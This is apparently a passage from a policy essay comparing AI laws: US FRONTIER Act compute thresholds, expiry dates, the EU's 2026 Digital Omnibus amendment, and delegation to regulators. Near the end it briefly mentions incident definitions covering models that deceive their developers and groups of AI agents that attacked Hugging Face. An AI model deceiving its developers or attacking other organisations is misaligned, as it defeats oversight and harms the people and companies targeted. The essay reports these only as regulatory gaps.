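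Supporters can argue that Congress should decide which companies carry new burdens, rather than an official whom voters can't remove. A start-up can plan its business knowing that no regulator will suddenly bring it under the code, and an administration can't lower the threshold to catch a company it dislikes. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so each year more companies will cross the level of 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that by the end of 2028 some models above that level will be far behind the frontier. If such models prove harmless, the regulator will need to exclude them.

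The argument for letting the threshold fall is that better algorithms produce the same capability with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take only an eighth as much after two years:

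10^26 ÷ 2^(24/8) = 1.25 × 10^25

By the first two-yearly review, a developer could train a model as capable as today's frontier models while staying far below the threshold. The time it takes for the compute needed to halve is uncertain, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, but even at 14 months it would fall to about 3 × 10^25 operations.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on where the danger begins. If models trained with just over 10^26 operations are safe, models that match them using less compute will be safe too, and the threshold should rise. It should fall if those models can help someone make a weapon, because the ones that match them with less compute probably can as well. A regulator will know more about this in 2028 than Congress does now, which is a good reason to let it move the threshold in either direction. The case for an upward-only rule is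 stronger for the revenue and spending thresholds, because inflation gradually pushes smaller companies above a fixed sum.

Congress could keep some control over reductions by setting a lower limit, such as 10^25 operations, and delaying each reduction for six months, which would give Congress time to pass a law against it. It can't copy the EU's objection procedure exactly, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress may not cancel an official's decision without passing a measure and presenting it to the president. The power to make reductions would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a law that gave an agency similarly general guidance on how much money to raise from telephone companies.

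### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider a law. The June draft would have ended the transparency and audit duties after three years, along with the bar on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies would want to keep the bar and safety groups would want to keep the duties, so the shared date would have given both a reason to negotiate a renewal. The July bill sets no expiry date for either.

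Three years is a long time in AI development but a short time to test a new system of oversight. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called it "a lifetime in AI" in December, when he criticised the freeze on state laws that had been in the June draft. At one doubling every four months, three years allows nine doublings, a roughly 500-fold increase. But if the FRONTIER Act expired after three years, and the largest developers did not have to hire an IVO for the first 18 months, Congress might have only two or three regular reports from each IVO before deciding whether to renew the system.

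Laws can also expire when almost nobody wants them to. The federal programme that protected American chemical plants from terrorism lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. A frontier code could expire the same way during a dispute over the budget or any other subject.

It would be safer to put an expiry date only on the ban on state laws. If Congress then failed to act, the federal duties would continue and the states would regain the power to add their own. Companies that wanted a single national rulebook would have to persuade Congress that the federal duties were still adequate. This would also help keep the code current, because the best-funded lobbyists would want Congress to revisit it.

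### The EU's amending law of 2026

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI was the first formal amendment to the AI Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the products covered by EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal in May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The process took eight months, so the EU can change an AI law quickly when a deadline is close and its institutions want the same result.

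The main change delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay will have a lasting effect because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A developer could therefore release a recruitment program in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the new standards.

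*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. The European standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025. Companies had also asked for more time, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June 2025. Civil society groups objected that the Commission was weakening people's rights to satisfy industry.

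The delay did not affect the frontier duties, since the amending law left the rules for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55) unchanged. But it removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and developers can rely on a code that passes. This makes a revised code slightly easier to adopt, but the Commission can no longer make a good code binding on companies that refuse to sign it. It can still write common rules itself if it finds the code inadequate.

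The AI Office already supervised some products built on general-purpose models. Since 2 August, it has been the only authority for systems that a developer or its corporate group builds on its own model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). OpenAI's ChatGPT is one such system. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect a company's offices in the EU, copy its records, question staff and make the company's promises binding.

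The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on the companies behind these systems, or about $8.9 million a day for the developer with $65 billion in revenue from the earlier examples. But the new penalties enforce only the rules on AI systems, such as those on labelling and banned uses. A developer could not face them for failing to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon. This looks like a missed opportunity, since lawmakers could have extended the daily penalties to models when they drafted the clause.

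The inspection powers may help indirectly, because the AI Office can use the information it collects about a system for any purpose of the AI Act, which also covers models. Documents from an inspection of a chatbot could therefore support a case about the model behind it. However, EU courts would object if the office used the chatbot as a pretext for investigating the model, and its inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco.

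The law's changes are partly adaptation but mostly a retreat, despite its stated aim of keeping the same level of protection. The delay to the high-risk rules had a practical reason, since companies can't easily follow standards that don't exist. But the EU institutions and member states were responsible for much of the missing preparation, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards were ready, with the two new dates as final deadlines. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which give more certainty but would keep the duties suspended even if the standards arrived early. The law also relaxed a duty to train staff about AI.

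The stronger AI Office and the new bans on sexual images and child abuse material are better examples of adaptation. The bans took effect in December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amending law, while the act's original bans had taken almost four years. The amending law did little good or harm for frontier models. Lawmakers left the safety duties in place when they could have postponed them too, but did not clarify how those duties apply to internal models or to attacks during testing.

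Colorado reopened its 2024 AI Act in a similar way but went further. EPIC complained that the replacement, signed in May 2026, removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. Both laws changed before their main duties had begun, so legislators were responding to predictions about the cost of compliance.

### Detail or delegation

A detailed statute sets out exactly what companies must do and is hard for officials to weaken quietly, but it soon goes out of date. In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, on which GPT-3 answered about 44 per cent of questions correctly. If the Commission's 2021 proposal had defined the most capable models as those that answer more than 80 per cent, GPT-4 would have met that definition in March 2023, and many small models that anyone can download would have met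 it a few years later. The regulator would then have had to apply the rule to all of them or wait for an amendment.

Giving officials the power to choose the test avoids this, but each choice gives companies another chance to lobby. A company that loses a vote in the legislature can try again when the agency drafts its rules, with fewer people watching. It can then challenge the result in court, where judges no longer defer to the agency's interpretation of the statute. The code's strength also depends on the official in charge. A president who dislikes the code could have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary who raises the thresholds, approves weak IVOs and makes no changes after each yearly review, without asking Congress to repeal anything.

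Each decision can be assigned to the body best suited to make it. The statute should contain the provisions that the legislature does not want officials to give up, such as the duty to assess catastrophic risk, outside checking, the deadline for reporting incidents and the maximum penalties. The regulator can choose the tests and numerical limits, which depend on technical knowledge that changes every few months. For the reasons given above, the regulator should also set the compute threshold, but within limits set in the statute.

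Delegation is more likely to survive a court challenge if the statute clearly defines what the official may decide. The FRONTIER Act does this well for thresholds but less well for frameworks, where the Under Secretary must "address" a list of subjects. A developer could argue that this wording allows rules about what a framework discusses but not about how safe a model must be. Adding the words "including minimum levels of protection" would settle the point and give a judge much less reason to overrule a demanding standard.

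### What has aged worst and best

The high-risk chapter of the EU act has aged worst so far. The Commission designed it in 2021 for single-purpose programs and made it depend on technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist. By the time it was supposed to apply, most of it did not fit the market and was behind schedule. Although that chapter is separate from the frontier code, the FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness, because its most demanding check depends on IVOs that do not yet exist.

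The compute thresholds have become outdated most visibly among the rules for frontier models. Only a few known models exceeded 10^25 operations when EU negotiators chose that number, but dozens did within two years. The Commission can adjust the threshold, and can designate individual models below it in the meantime. California can change its threshold only by passing another law.

Definitions of incidents have aged almost as badly, and faster. California's definition was ten months old when the attack on Hugging Face exposed its gaps. The drafters had considered models that deceive their developers, but apparently not groups of agents that attack another company.

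The general duties have lasted best. Developers still have to publish a framework, assess serious risks and protect their model weights, and nobody has needed to rewrite those duties to cover agents or new training methods. The EU left its version unchanged even when it postponed much of the rest of the AI Act. But these duties are new, and regulators have not yet had to enforce them against a developer that disputes their meaning. A duty to assess and reduce risk will always sound current, but the first contested case will test whether it is precise enough to make a developer change a model.
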